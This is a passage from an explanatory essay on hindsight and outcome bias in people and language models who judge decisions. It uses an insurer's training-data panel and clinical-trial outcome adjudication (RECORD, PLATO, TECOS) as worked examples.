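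Fischhoff then told 80 other students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely than uninformed students did, which was not significantly smaller than the earlier difference. A third class guessed how uninformed students elsewhere had answered, and those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who didn't. The insurer therefore can't expect much from telling its panel to ignore what happened later.

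Replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists three attempts. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no difference in their main test. An exploratory analysis that pooled all the comparisons found a small effect of 0.12 standard deviations. The third attempt, by Pinto (2024), is listed as a failure, but it may describe the same data as Seda and colleagues, because the sentence quoted in the record is almost identical to one in their summary.

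These replications leave the size of the effect uncertain for people who read short texts about events in which they have no personal stake. Personal involvement can even reverse the effect. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (Groß and Bayen, 2021) describes an experiment in which people who had lost money on a risky share purchase in an invented story rated the loss as less foreseeable afterwards than before. Other studies have found that people rate bad outcomes as more foreseeable afterwards. If the insurer's panel had approved the agent's rules itself, its members might prefer to believe that nobody could have foreseen the fraud.

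### Outcome bias in experiments

In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions that differed in who made them and how they turned out. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated one of these cases with 692 people online. In the case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Each participant read one version, in which either the man or his physician decided to go ahead and the operation either succeeded or failed, and rated the decision from −3 to 3.

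Participants rated the decision 1.78 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. The gap was larger when the physician had decided (1.36 points) than when the patient had (0.86). Participants knew the risk in both versions, so the result of a single operation gave them almost no information about whether the decision was sensible.

Only 44 participants said that the outcome should not count, and even they rated the successful decision higher, at 1.71 against 0.96. Most of the others thought that outcomes should count, so the insurer would have to convince its panel that they should not, as well as help it to ignore them.

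*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, used a stricter version of the case. The operation had a death rate of 8% in the version where it succeeded and 2% in the version where the patient died. The decision that ended in death was therefore the better one, yet people rated it 0.88 on average and rated the decision that ended in success 1.66. In a later round of the survey, the scores were 1.04 and 1.64.

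### Physicians judging physicians

Experts who judge work in their own field also show outcome bias. For *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 real anaesthesia cases and wrote a second version of each. They changed only the patient's injury, from mild and reversible to severe and irreversible, or vice versa. The 112 anaesthesiologists who reviewed the cases were about 30% more likely to call the care substandard when the injury was severe.

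That design can't show whether bad outcomes lower the rating or good ones raise it. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, added a group that learned no outcome. They sent four cases to 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians. In three cases the outcome made a large difference to the share who rated the care as adequate:

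| Case, with the intended quality of care | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good) | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma (below average) | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain (poor) | 5% | 8% | 24% |

In the first case, a bad outcome made good care look inadequate, while a good outcome made little difference. The reverse happened in the chest pain case, where a good outcome made poor care look better. In the fourth case, a headache with excellent care, the outcome had no detectable effect. More experienced doctors were just as affected as their colleagues.

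The same doctors also showed hindsight bias. In the abdominal pain case, those who had read no outcome estimated the risk of a bad outcome at 15%, while those who had read that the outcome was bad estimated it at 32%.

Supervisors who grade trainees resemble a panel that produces training data even more closely. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) gave six cases to 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners in Rotterdam. In one case, the trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The case has two versions with the same reasoning and the same oversight, but the patient recovers in one and turns out to have a clot in the other. Each supervisor saw three cases with good outcomes and three with bad ones.

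The same work scored an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient didn't. The pass mark in the Netherlands is 6, so only the first average is a pass.

Reading the supervisors' comments would not have revealed the bias. The supervisors made more criticisms after a bad ending (2.35 per case against 1.80), but about 97% of their comments concerned the trainee's reasoning, not the result. They also rescored each case after writing their comments, and the scores didn't change. An insurer that checks its panel's written reasons could likewise find detailed, sensible criticism of the agent's work and not notice that the panel would have criticized less if the claim had ended well.

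### When the outcome is evidence

A defender of the panel could reply that outcomes tell us something about decisions, because careless ones end badly more often. This is true when the evaluator knows less than the actor did. Suppose the insurer's panel sees only a one-page summary of each payment. The agent verified the invoice in 80% of cases and skipped this step in 20%, and the summary doesn't show which. Fraudsters receive 2% of the verified payments and 12% of the others. If a payment turns out to be fraudulent, the probability that the agent skipped the check is

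$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.12}{0.20 \times 0.12 + 0.80 \times 0.02} = 60\%$$

The panel is right to think less of the decision, because the fraud raised this probability from 20% to 60%. But if the full log shows that the agent verified the invoice, the panel can no longer learn anything about that step from the fraud. *Prior and Prejudice* (2020) includes this condition in its definition of outcome bias, which is judging a decision by its result despite having all the information the decision-maker had.

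The reply is therefore stronger for surgeons than for many AI agents, because a surgeon sees and feels things that never reach the medical record. An agent's log can contain every document it opened and every message it sent, though it may not show why the agent acted as it did. The reply also fails if the actor couldn't have known either. For example, if an agent paid because of a forgery that no available check would have exposed, the forgery is not evidence against the agent.

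An evaluator can also learn from an outcome how risky such cases are in general. Fischhoff imagined a judge who has seen four identical wars, of which the Gurkas won two. After another Gurka victory, that judge can properly raise the estimated probability of a Gurka win above 50%. Fischhoff doubted that this explained his results, and the students' estimates rose even for outcomes that had never happened.

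The same arithmetic shows how large a revision one case can justify. If a doctor's estimate of 15% rests on 50 remembered patients, one more bad outcome should raise it to about 17%. In Plaum and colleagues' study, the doctors who had read of a bad outcome estimated 32%. That would be the right revision if the earlier estimate had rested on only about four patients.

Over thousands of decisions, outcomes are very good evidence about a rule. If 10% of an insurer's payments under one rule turn out to be fraudulent and 1% under another, the insurer should count that difference when comparing the rules. It would be a mistake to also mark down each payment that turned out to be fraudulent, because that counts the same evidence twice.

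### How the bias gets into training

Suppose the insurer compares two rules for small burst-pipe claims, again called A and B. Rule A pays at once, and 10% of its payments go to fraudulent claims. Rule B sends an inspector first, which lowers that share to 1%. The panel knows these rates but not how any particular claim turned out. On a scale of 1 to 10, it gives rule A's decisions 7.00 and rule B's 6.95, because the expense and delay of inspections slightly outweigh the fraud they prevent. These scores are what the rules merit, and they already include the cost of the fraud.

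Now the panel learns how each claim ended. If it reacts as the Dutch supervisors did, a bad ending takes 1.01 points off. Assuming that a good ending adds nothing, the average scores are

$$\text{A: } 7.00 - 0.10 \times 1.01 = 6.90 \qquad \text{B: } 6.95 - 0.01 \times 1.01 = 6.94$$

Rule B is now ahead because the panel has counted the fraud twice. Any penalty above 0.05/0.09 = 0.56 points would put it ahead, so a bias little more than half as strong would have the same effect.

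The reward model has to score an action before anyone knows the outcome, so it can't penalize only the payments that end badly. It learns to spread the penalty over all of rule A's decisions, taking 0.10 points off every immediate payment, including the 90% that go to honest customers. Collecting more rulings would only make the insurer more certain of the wrong ranking.

The loss in this example is small because rule B is only 0.05 points worse. With these rates, a penalty of 1.01 can't reverse a difference in merit of more than about 0.09 points. But RLHF can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in behaviour. By the formula in the section on changing standards, with *λ* = 0.02 and even starting odds, the unbiased scores would produce odds of about 12 to 1 in favour of rule A, while the biased scores produce odds of nearly 8 to 1 in favour of rule B.

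### Reviewing only the failures

The effect can be far larger if the panel reviews only cases that went wrong. Plaum and colleagues expect this to be common in medicine, where poor outcomes are likely to prompt more investigations even if the care was the same.

Suppose the panel reviews only fraudulent payments and rules each one right or wrong, with a pass mark of 6. Rule A's fraudulent payments score 5.99 and rule B's score 5.94, so the panel rules them all wrong. Out of 10,000 payments under each rule, that makes 1,000 "wrong" rulings for rule A and 100 for rule B. An insurer that counts every unreviewed payment as correct will conclude that rule A is wrong 10% of the time and rule B 1% of the time.

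The rulings now reflect only the outcomes. When the panel reviewed every case, a lead of more than 0.09 points would have kept rule A in front. Here rule B would win even if its decisions deserved only 3 out of 10, because nobody reviews the 99% of cases that ended well.

The panel also has no honest invoices to compare with the fraudulent ones. Suppose 30% of honest invoices and 30% of fraudulent ones lack a phone number. Among rule A's 1,000 fraudulent payments, the panel finds 300 without a number and may decide that this was an obvious warning sign, much as Fischhoff's students decided that the officers' caution had been important. It never sees the 2,700 honest invoices that also lacked one. An agent trained to refuse claims without a phone number would turn away nine honest customers for every fraudster, which is no better than refusing claims at random.

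Finally, a review of only failures misses bad decisions that happened to end well. The random sample recommended earlier for selective labels also solves this problem, as long as it includes payments nobody has complained about.

### What reduces the bias

Telling people to ignore the outcome had little effect in Fischhoff's experiments, and writing down detailed feedback had none in those by van Sassen and colleagues. More active methods have had some success. In 1988, Hal Arkes and colleagues reduced hindsight bias by asking neuropsychologists to write down a reason why each possible diagnosis might be correct. This may work by helping people imagine how things could have gone differently, which Fischhoff described as difficult for those who know what happened. Aiyer and colleagues cite experiments by Sezer and colleagues (2016) in which drawing attention to the decision-maker's intentions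 before the rating reduced outcome bias.

**Hiding the outcome.** Evaluators can't be influenced by an outcome they don't know. The doctors in Plaum and colleagues' study who learned no outcome show what such ratings look like, with 84% calling the abdominal pain care adequate. (Clinical trials hide a different fact, the patient's treatment, from the committees that classify outcomes.)

Deleting the last line of the file may not be enough, because people who write up a case afterwards choose what to include. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) examined tests of medical AI built from hospital discharge summaries. Language models found the right diagnosis much more easily from these summaries than from a reconstruction of what was known when the patient arrived. The paper treats this difference as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. The insurer should therefore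 save a copy of each file at the time of the decision and give the panel that copy.

A panel that sees only the old file can't tell that an invoice was forged, which the insurer also needs to know. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of clinical AI systems, uses two separate reviews. One judges each decision by the evidence available at the time. The other sees the later evidence and checks whether the system used information it shouldn't have had, but doesn't score the quality of care. Each piece of evidence has a random four-character code, so if a system cites the code of an item it hasn't received yet, the citation shows that it had information it shouldn't have had.

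The insurer could split its panel in the same way. One group would score decisions from the stored files, and another would find out what happened afterward. The insurer would use the second group's findings to estimate how often each rule goes wrong, but not to change the scores of individual decisions.

**Recording judgments in advance.** People also misremember what they thought before they knew the outcome. Fischhoff describes a study he ran with Ruth Beyth that asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Up to six months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. A written record prevents this error, and the adjuster's next-day grades already provide one. The grades can't reflect evidence that arrives later, so the insurer should add new facts to the record without overwriting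 the old grade.

The insurer should also hide the old grade from the panel until the panel has ruled. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that language models judge less independently when they see earlier scores, and the same may be true of people.

If the panel has to know the outcomes, the insurer can still measure how much a bad outcome lowers the panel's scores. It can write two versions of some practice files, one with a good ending and one with a bad ending, and give each version to half of the panel. Adding the measured difference to the scores of decisions that ended badly would correct the average, but it would overcorrect some decisions, since the outcome had no detectable effect on ratings of excellent care in Plaum and colleagues' study.

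Feedback after simulated outcomes, described in the previous section, has the same weakness if the evaluator sees only one simulated future. But a simulator, unlike real life, can produce 100 futures for the same decision. An evaluator who sees that 5 of them end badly learns how risky the decision was, rather than how lucky one outcome was.

### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models to judge the actions of other models, so the same biases could enter training even without a human panel. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias, and found each bias in at least some of the models. In a study by Almeida and colleagues (2024), models judging legal responsibility showed much larger hindsight effects than people did.

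Newer models do better at setting an outcome aside. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) used 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. In one session, a model estimated how likely an outcome was without knowing what happened. In a separate session, it was told that the outcome had happened and estimated how likely it would have seemed from the situation alone. The main test covered GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. When told to set the outcome aside, all four rated it slightly less likely than they had without knowing it, by at least 0.3 to 2.4 points depending on the model. Fischhoff's students had erred by 9.2 points in the other direction.

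The models may have been overcorrecting. When Jhang left out the instruction to set the outcome aside, Sonnet's estimates rose by 3.9 points and those from Gemini's higher setting rose by 0.9. The situations came from a public dataset, so the models may also have seen them in training. Asking Gemini's higher setting for five estimates instead of one didn't help, and moved its answers about 4.5 points towards the outcome.

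This experiment measured probabilities, so it tests hindsight bias but not outcome bias. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing outcome bias. Language models rated how well coding agents had worked in 1,255 recorded attempts to write software tests. The researchers then classed the attempts as good or bad by a hidden criterion that neither agent nor judge had seen. The probability that a good attempt got a higher rating than a bad one rose by 0.103 when the judge was also told whether the attempt had officially succeeded. Yan and colleagues call this an inflation, since anyone who knows the official result already has that information. A developer who wants the rating to add information beyond the official result should therefore keep that result from the judge.

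The judge in *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of criticisms of AI agents, rates each step using only the information the agent had at that point, without seeing the later steps. Without such a restriction, a correct result can also hide bad work. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among the known biases of model judges, which may ignore errors in the reasoning if the final answer is right. The doctors who excused poor care of chest pain because the patient recovered showed a similar bias.

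None of these experiments had a leading model grade the same decision with two different endings, as van Sassen and colleagues had their supervisors do. The insurer could run this test cheaply. A model also has a practical advantage over a panel member who has heard the outcome, because the insurer can start a new session that doesn't include it. This may not be enough for a well-publicised case, since the outcome could be in the model's training data.

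Models also judge their own decisions when they write notes for later use. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether chance results affect these notes. In each of 256 invented tasks, such as sending invoices, an agent could use one of two tools. In the log, the better tool had worked in 80% to 93% of past runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. The better tool then failed once, and a model wrote a lesson from that run. A new session of the same model read the lesson and the full log, then chose a tool for the next run.

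Across 11 models, the new session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. When an irrelevant note replaced the lesson, the rate was 0.4%, even though the session still had the information about the failure. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39% of runs after reading its own lesson, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Good luck had almost no effect, as the models chose the worse tool again only 0.4% of the time after it had succeeded by chance.

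Part of the effect may have been reasonable caution. The lesson's effect was only 4 percentage points in the half of the logs that included a statement that failures were independent of each other. It was 18 points in the other half, where a failure could have meant that the tool had just broken. An outcome is legitimate evidence in that case, although the lesson contained no information that wasn't already in the new session.

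Instructions helped these models more than they helped Fischhoff's students. When Nakayashiki told the models to consider, before writing, whether the decision had been sound given what was known at the time, the share of wrong choices fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. A different instruction, the same after successes and failures, allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change. It lowered the share to 3.1%. Neither instruction worked for every model. Nakayashiki tested them only with chance failures, so it is unknown whether a model given these instructions would still notice that a tool had really stopped working.

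## How clinical trials produce late verdicts

Large clinical trials routinely produce late verdicts. A patient in a trial goes into hospital with chest pain, and months later doctors who have never met the patient decide from the paperwork whether it was a heart attack. Researchers call this adjudication. Many trials also record what the patient's own doctors concluded, so researchers can check how much the later ruling changes.

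### From suspected event to ruling

The organisers first write definitions so that hospitals in different countries apply the same standard. *Effects of the Endpoint Adjudication Process on the Results* (Hata, Arima and colleagues, 2013) describes the definitions used in ADVANCE, a trial of blood pressure and blood sugar treatment in 11,140 people with diabetes. The definition of a heart attack required two of three signs: typical symptoms for at least 15 minutes, a diagnostic change in the electrocardiogram (ECG), or raised blood markers of heart damage. Autopsy findings also counted.

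The forms have to match the definitions. In 2011 the organisers of POINT, a trial of clot-preventing drugs after minor strokes, defined a category of death from blocked blood vessels but didn't add it to the form that local doctors filled in. Farrant, Easton and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process on the Results*, found that the committee and the local doctors agreed on 58% of these deaths, of which there were only about ten, compared with 94% of heart attacks. The insurer would have the same problem if its panel adopted the August rule on medical reports but kept using July's form.

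Next, someone has to find the events. Local doctors may overlook some, and those who know which drug a patient takes may report selectively. When researchers at Duke University re-examined a diabetes trial called RECORD, they ran a computer program over the trial's database and also read the paper records. *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) reports that they found 2,101 suspected heart attacks, 49 of them only by reading the records. The committee confirmed 137 of the 2,101.

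Trials tolerate this many false alarms so that they miss very few real events. Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, advise against sending a committee only the events that local doctors suspect, unless the threshold for suspicion is extremely low. If local doctors miss 10% of real events and the committee misses 5% of those it receives, the trial loses 14.5% of its events, compared with 5% if the committee reviewed every patient.

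Staff then assemble a file for each suspected event. In POINT it contained hospital summaries, specialists' notes, scan reports, laboratory results and a short account by the local doctor. This helps prevent rulings based on incomplete evidence, but it works much better soon after the event. In *Methodology of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial*, Lopes, Dickerson and colleagues report sending hospitals 127 requests for more information about deaths, many of which had occurred years earlier. Only 23 requests produced anything new, and 43 got no answer. Some of the local research groups no longer existed.

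Before the committee sees a file, staff remove anything that shows which treatment the patient had, so that a reviewer who hopes the new drug works can't favour it. In the RECORD trial, patients and their doctors knew the treatment, but the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, deleted the names of the trial drug and every other drug for lowering blood sugar from the files, because these could have revealed it. Coordinators at Duke checked the files again before passing them on.

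Two reviewers now judge the file independently, which protects against one person's slips. If they disagree in POINT, a third reviewer judges the file, and the committee's chair decides if all three differ. Kahan and colleagues calculate what a majority of three can achieve. If each reviewer wrongly sees an event in 10% of the cases without one, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong in

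$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8\%$$

of those cases. If all three always make the same mistakes, the rate stays at 10%. The insurer would therefore gain less from three adjusters who trained together than from three with different backgrounds. More than three reviewers generally add little.

Other trials settle disagreements by discussion. In RECORD, at least three doctors met and reached a consensus. In a discussion, one reviewer can point out a laboratory result that another overlooked, but their judgments are then no longer independent. Kahan and colleagues recommend whichever method produces fewer errors in the given trial.

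To check its own work, the Duke team had a committee review a random 5% of the cases again without knowing the first ruling. For deaths, the sample leaned towards the earliest rulings. This can reveal evaluator drift, as can the repeated files suggested earlier for the insurer's panel. POINT had no such step, and Farrant and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure whether reviewers stayed consistent during a trial that enrolled patients for more than seven years.

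### What the committee still sees

A committee that rules on a death doesn't know which treatment the patient received, but it does know that the patient died. Hiding the treatment therefore guards against favouritism much more than against hindsight.

Hindsight matters less in medicine than it would for the insurer, because the committee classifies events rather than rating anyone's decisions. Whether a patient had a heart attack doesn't depend on whether they later died of it. Hindsight is more of a risk when reviewers have to reason backwards from the outcome. If a patient with cancer dies and the file contains nothing about the last few months, knowing about the death can make the cancer seem an obvious explanation.

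The insurer could remove the model version and the name of the rule from each file. This would stop panel members who like the new model from judging it leniently. But it wouldn't prevent outcome bias, because the panel would still know about a fraud conviction.

Some files would also reveal which rule the agent used. If only one rule sends an inspector, for example, an inspector's report identifies that rule. A panel often can't judge a payment without the report, whereas Duke's reviewers could diagnose a heart attack without knowing which diabetes drugs the patient took.

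### How much the rulings change

Committees reject many of the events that local doctors report but rarely change a trial's conclusion. A review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, covered 47 trials in which both a committee and local doctors had judged a subjective outcome. The reviewers calculated each treatment's effect as an odds ratio, once from the committee's diagnoses and once from the local doctors', and divided one result by the other. Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery (2022), in *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?*, report that the average ratio was 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.04), meaning that the choice of diagnoses made no detectable difference on average.

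In the ADVANCE trial, for example, local doctors reported at least one main event for 2,443 participants. The committee confirmed 2,077 of these (85%) and added 48 others. The blood pressure treatment reduced such events by 8% according to the local diagnoses and by 9% according to the committee's. The blood sugar treatment reduced them by 8% and 10%, respectively.

The reason is that the mistakes were about as common in every treatment group. Let *φ* be the share of non-events that reviewers wrongly count as events, and *θ* the share of real events they miss. In a group where the true share of patients with an event is *p*, the recorded share is

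$$p(1-\theta) + (1-p)\varphi = \varphi + p\,(1-\varphi-\theta)$$

When researchers subtract one group's result from the other's, the first *φ* cancels, and the recorded difference is the true difference multiplied by (1 − *φ* − *θ*). Kahan and colleagues give the example of a true difference of 20 percentage points, which shrinks to 18 if both error rates are 5% and to 14 if both are 15%. If the treatment has no effect, the expected difference is still zero, whatever the error rates.

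Mistakes don't cancel out if they depend on the treatment. Godolphin and colleagues describe simulations based on five stroke trials, in which misclassifying between about 2% and 6% of participants in one treatment's favour was enough to change the result. Random mistakes had to affect a very large share of events to do the same, 65% in one simulated trial of 5,000 patients.

A committee is therefore most useful when the local doctors know who got which treatment. The Cochrane review found a hint of this in its 47 trials, though the pattern could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.07). Godolphin and colleagues had earlier examined 15 stroke trials and found no sign of it. They also estimate that adjudication costs about £2,300 for each outcome it corrects.

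An event that a committee rejects may still be real. Wandel, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials*, compared seven trials with 46,691 patients. Committees confirmed between 61.6% and 88.0% of the hospital stays that local doctors had attributed to heart failure. Patients whose stays were rejected were evidently as ill as those whose stays were confirmed. In the largest of the heart failure trials, 36.7% of patients died after a confirmed stay and 36.4% after a rejected one, compared with 14.2% of patients who had no such stay.

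Wandel and colleagues point out that a committee with strict criteria may reject an event only because the documents are incomplete. A trial can still compare two drugs despite such rejections. But an insurer that wants training data should give its panel a third option, "not enough evidence". Otherwise, a developer might treat every unproven mistake as a correct decision.

### The dispute over PLATO

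PLATO compared two drugs that prevent blood clots, ticagrelor and clopidogrel, in 18,624 patients with a heart attack or unstable angina. Within a year, 9.8% of patients on ticagrelor and 11.7% of those on clopidogrel had a heart attack or stroke or died of vascular causes. Despite this result, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not approve the manufacturer's first application, according to The BMJ.

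Critics argue that the committee created part of ticagrelor's benefit. Serebruany, Ziai and colleagues (2025) obtained the committee's rulings from the FDA after a lawsuit and reported on them in *Impact of Central Event Adjudication on the PLATO Trial Results*. The committee had disagreed with the local doctors on 211 of the 1,878 events behind the main result, and 139 of these differences favoured ticagrelor while 72 favoured clopidogrel. The researchers also cite FDA reviews in which ticagrelor's benefit was not statistically significant when based on the local doctors' reports.

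The counts are more convincing than the statistics calculated from them. Serebruany and colleagues put the odds of such an imbalance at one in 485 trillion, but a fair coin tossed 211 times would split this unevenly about once in 200,000 tries. Some of their confidence intervals don't contain the corresponding estimates. Across all 10,704 events the committee judged, the disagreements were nearly balanced, with 2,706 in favour of ticagrelor and 2,535 in favour of clopidogrel.

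The trial's investigators have a different explanation. In *Ticagrelor effects on myocardial infarction and the impact of event adjudication*, they report that the committee also looked for heart attacks in blood test results and so found more of them than the local doctors had:

| | Ticagrelor | Clopidogrel | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks reported by local doctors | 580 | 618 | 0.88 (0.78–1.00) |
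| Heart attacks counted by the committee | 610 | 689 | 0.84 (0.75–0.95) |

The hazard ratio compares how fast events occur in the two groups, and a value below 1 favours ticagrelor. The two estimates are close, but only the committee's is statistically significant.

The committee counted 30 more heart attacks than local doctors did in the ticagrelor group and 71 more in the clopidogrel group. A blind committee could have produced this gap if local doctors tended to miss a kind of heart attack that ticagrelor prevents, but so could a committee that knew the treatments and favoured ticagrelor. BMJ Group's *Investigation raises new concerns over landmark trial for top selling anti-platelet drug* reports that Peter Doshi, a senior editor at The BMJ, found problems in data reporting when he examined the trial's records. Serebruany and colleagues want regulators to order independent audits when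 they suspect that someone has learned which patients received which treatment.

### What happened and what caused it

Experts agree much better on what happened to a patient than on why. Researchers often measure agreement with a number called kappa, which allows for lucky matches:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

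In PROGRESS, a stroke prevention trial, local doctors and the committee sorted deaths into cardiovascular disease, cancer and other causes. Godolphin and colleagues report that the two groups agreed on 88% of the deaths, with a kappa of 0.79. In ENOS, another stroke trial, both groups also judged whether the treatment had caused each serious medical problem, on a five-step scale from "definitely" to "definitely not". They agreed on 54% of the cases, with a kappa of 0.31.

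The comparison isn't perfect, because five options leave more room for disagreement than three. But ENOS used a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, so the longer scale probably doesn't explain the whole gap. To decide whether a drug caused a problem, a doctor has to imagine what would have happened to the same patient without it, which no file records.

The insurer's panel would have the same difficulty. Its members would probably agree on whether a claimant became disabled, but disagree much more often on whether refusing the claim caused the disability. The insurer should therefore record these as separate rulings, so that doubts about the cause don't make the disability itself look uncertain.

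### How a definition can decide a result

Reviewers can apply a definition perfectly and still produce a misleading comparison. Lopes and colleagues set out two definitions of a heart attack. RECORD's original definition required a hospital stay, raised blood markers, and either typical symptoms or a new ECG abnormality. A newer draft definition by the FDA didn't require a hospital stay, counted silent heart attacks that show up only later on an ECG or a scan, and set special thresholds for patients who had just had a heart procedure.

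After doctors insert a stent to open an artery, blood markers above three times the normal limit are enough for the committee to record a heart attack under the FDA draft. After bypass surgery, the markers must exceed five times the limit, and the committee also needs other evidence, such as a newly blocked artery. The committee would therefore record a heart attack at four times the limit after a stent, but not after surgery.

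Suppose a trial compares the two procedures in 1,000 patients each, and the markers of 50 patients in each group peak at four times the limit. The stent group would have 50 recorded heart attacks and the surgery group none. There may be good medical reasons for the higher threshold for surgery, since surgery itself injures the heart. But which procedure looks safer would depend on the thresholds, however carefully the committee applied them.

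The diagnosis itself can also be hard. Hata and colleagues cite PURSUIT, a trial in patients with acute heart problems, where the treatment's estimated effect on heart attacks differed importantly depending on whether it was based on the committee's diagnoses or the unadjudicated ones. They suggest that a heart attack is harder to diagnose in patients who are already acutely ill.

An insurer's definition of an error can create the same problem. If overpayments count as errors from 100 dollars but underpayments only from 500 dollars, a payment rule that slightly overpays will look much worse than one that slightly underpays. Training on those rulings would teach the agent to underpay, even if every panel member applied the definition correctly.

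### Two trials judged twice

Regulators have occasionally asked for a second committee to rejudge a finished trial. The results show how much a late verdict depends on who gives it.

The RECORD trial ran from 2001 to 2008 and compared rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, with two older drugs in about 4,400 patients. In 2007, an analysis of shorter studies suggested that rosiglitazone caused heart attacks. RECORD found no overall increase in cardiovascular harm, but advisers to the FDA worried that the trial's doctors, who knew which patients were taking the drug, had missed or mishandled events. The FDA told GlaxoSmithKline to pay for a new evaluation, and Duke's committee judged every event twice, by the original definitions and by the FDA's new ones.

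| | Original committee | Duke, original definitions | Duke, FDA definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from cardiovascular or unknown causes | 131 | 184 | 184 |
| Patients with a heart attack | 120 | 128 | 134 |
| Patients with a stroke | 109 | 113 | 117 |
| Hazard ratio, all three combined | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Hazard ratio, heart attacks | 1.14 | 1.13 | 1.15 |

The hazard ratios hardly changed, and none of the differences between the drugs was statistically significant. The new definitions added 14 heart attacks and 4 strokes, mainly because they didn't require a hospital stay.

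The count of cardiovascular deaths, however, rose by 40%. Both committees had judged 251 of the deaths, and they disagreed on the cause of 52 (21%). Much of this disagreement involved patients with cancer who died with no recent information available. The original committee often attributed such deaths to cancer, while Duke's committee called the cause unknown. It did so for 17 deaths that the original committee had attributed to cancer. The trial's protocol counted unknown causes as cardiovascular, so these deaths moved from cancer to cardiovascular.

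The change had little effect on the comparison because it added similar numbers of cardiovascular or unknown deaths to both groups, 28 in the rosiglitazone group and 25 in the other.

Duke's reviewers thought that 35% of the events, and more than half of the deaths, had too little information for a confident ruling. When Mahaffey and colleagues left out all such events, the combined hazard ratio was 1.01, so including the uncertain cases hadn't masked a large effect. But the second committee couldn't judge events that nobody had recorded, or correct for other effects of doctors knowing the treatment. The *New England Journal of Medicine* said in a blog post that the new result was unlikely to satisfy the drug's critics (NEJM, 2013).

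The TECOS trial compared sitagliptin, another diabetes drug, with a placebo in 14,671 patients. Because related drugs had raised concerns about heart failure, the manufacturer, Merck, hired a second committee after feedback from the FDA. *Re‐adjudication of the Trial Evaluating Cardiovascular Outcomes with Sitagliptin (TECOS)* (Scirica, Im and colleagues, 2022) describes how this committee reviewed every hospital stay that might have been for heart failure, more than five years after the first committee had done so. It used the same definition and didn't know which treatment patients had received or how the first committee had ruled.

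| | Second committee: heart failure | Second committee: not heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| First committee: heart failure | 590 | 102 |
| First committee: not heart failure | 71 | 235 |

The committees agreed on 825 of 998 cases, or 82.7%. They would have agreed on 56% by chance, so kappa is only about 0.60. The hazard ratio for heart failure moved from 1.00 to 0.94, well within the margin of error, and the trial's conclusion did not change.

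The second committee was a little stricter. It rejected 102 events that the first had accepted and accepted 71 that the first had rejected. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about once in 50 tries. This doesn't prove that medical standards drifted over five years, because the second committee had different members and often had additional clinical data, and the first had used an algorithm for some of its rulings. Isolating drift would require the same people to judge the same files again.

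Scirica and colleagues note that no method can establish which committee was right in the disputed cases. Their rate of disagreement still gives a rough idea of how often each committee errs. If each is wrong at the same rate *e* and their mistakes are independent, they disagree in a share 2*e*(1 − *e*) of cases. A disagreement rate of 17.3% then means each is wrong about 10% of the time. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the true error rate is higher.

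### Language models as adjudicators

Because committees are slow and expensive, researchers have started to use language models for the same work. In *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Fu-LLM, on transcripts of phone calls from a Chinese trial of heart scans, in which staff called patients or their relatives after a year. From each of 1,046 transcripts, the model had to determine who was speaking and whether the patient had died, been in hospital, had surgery or taken medication.

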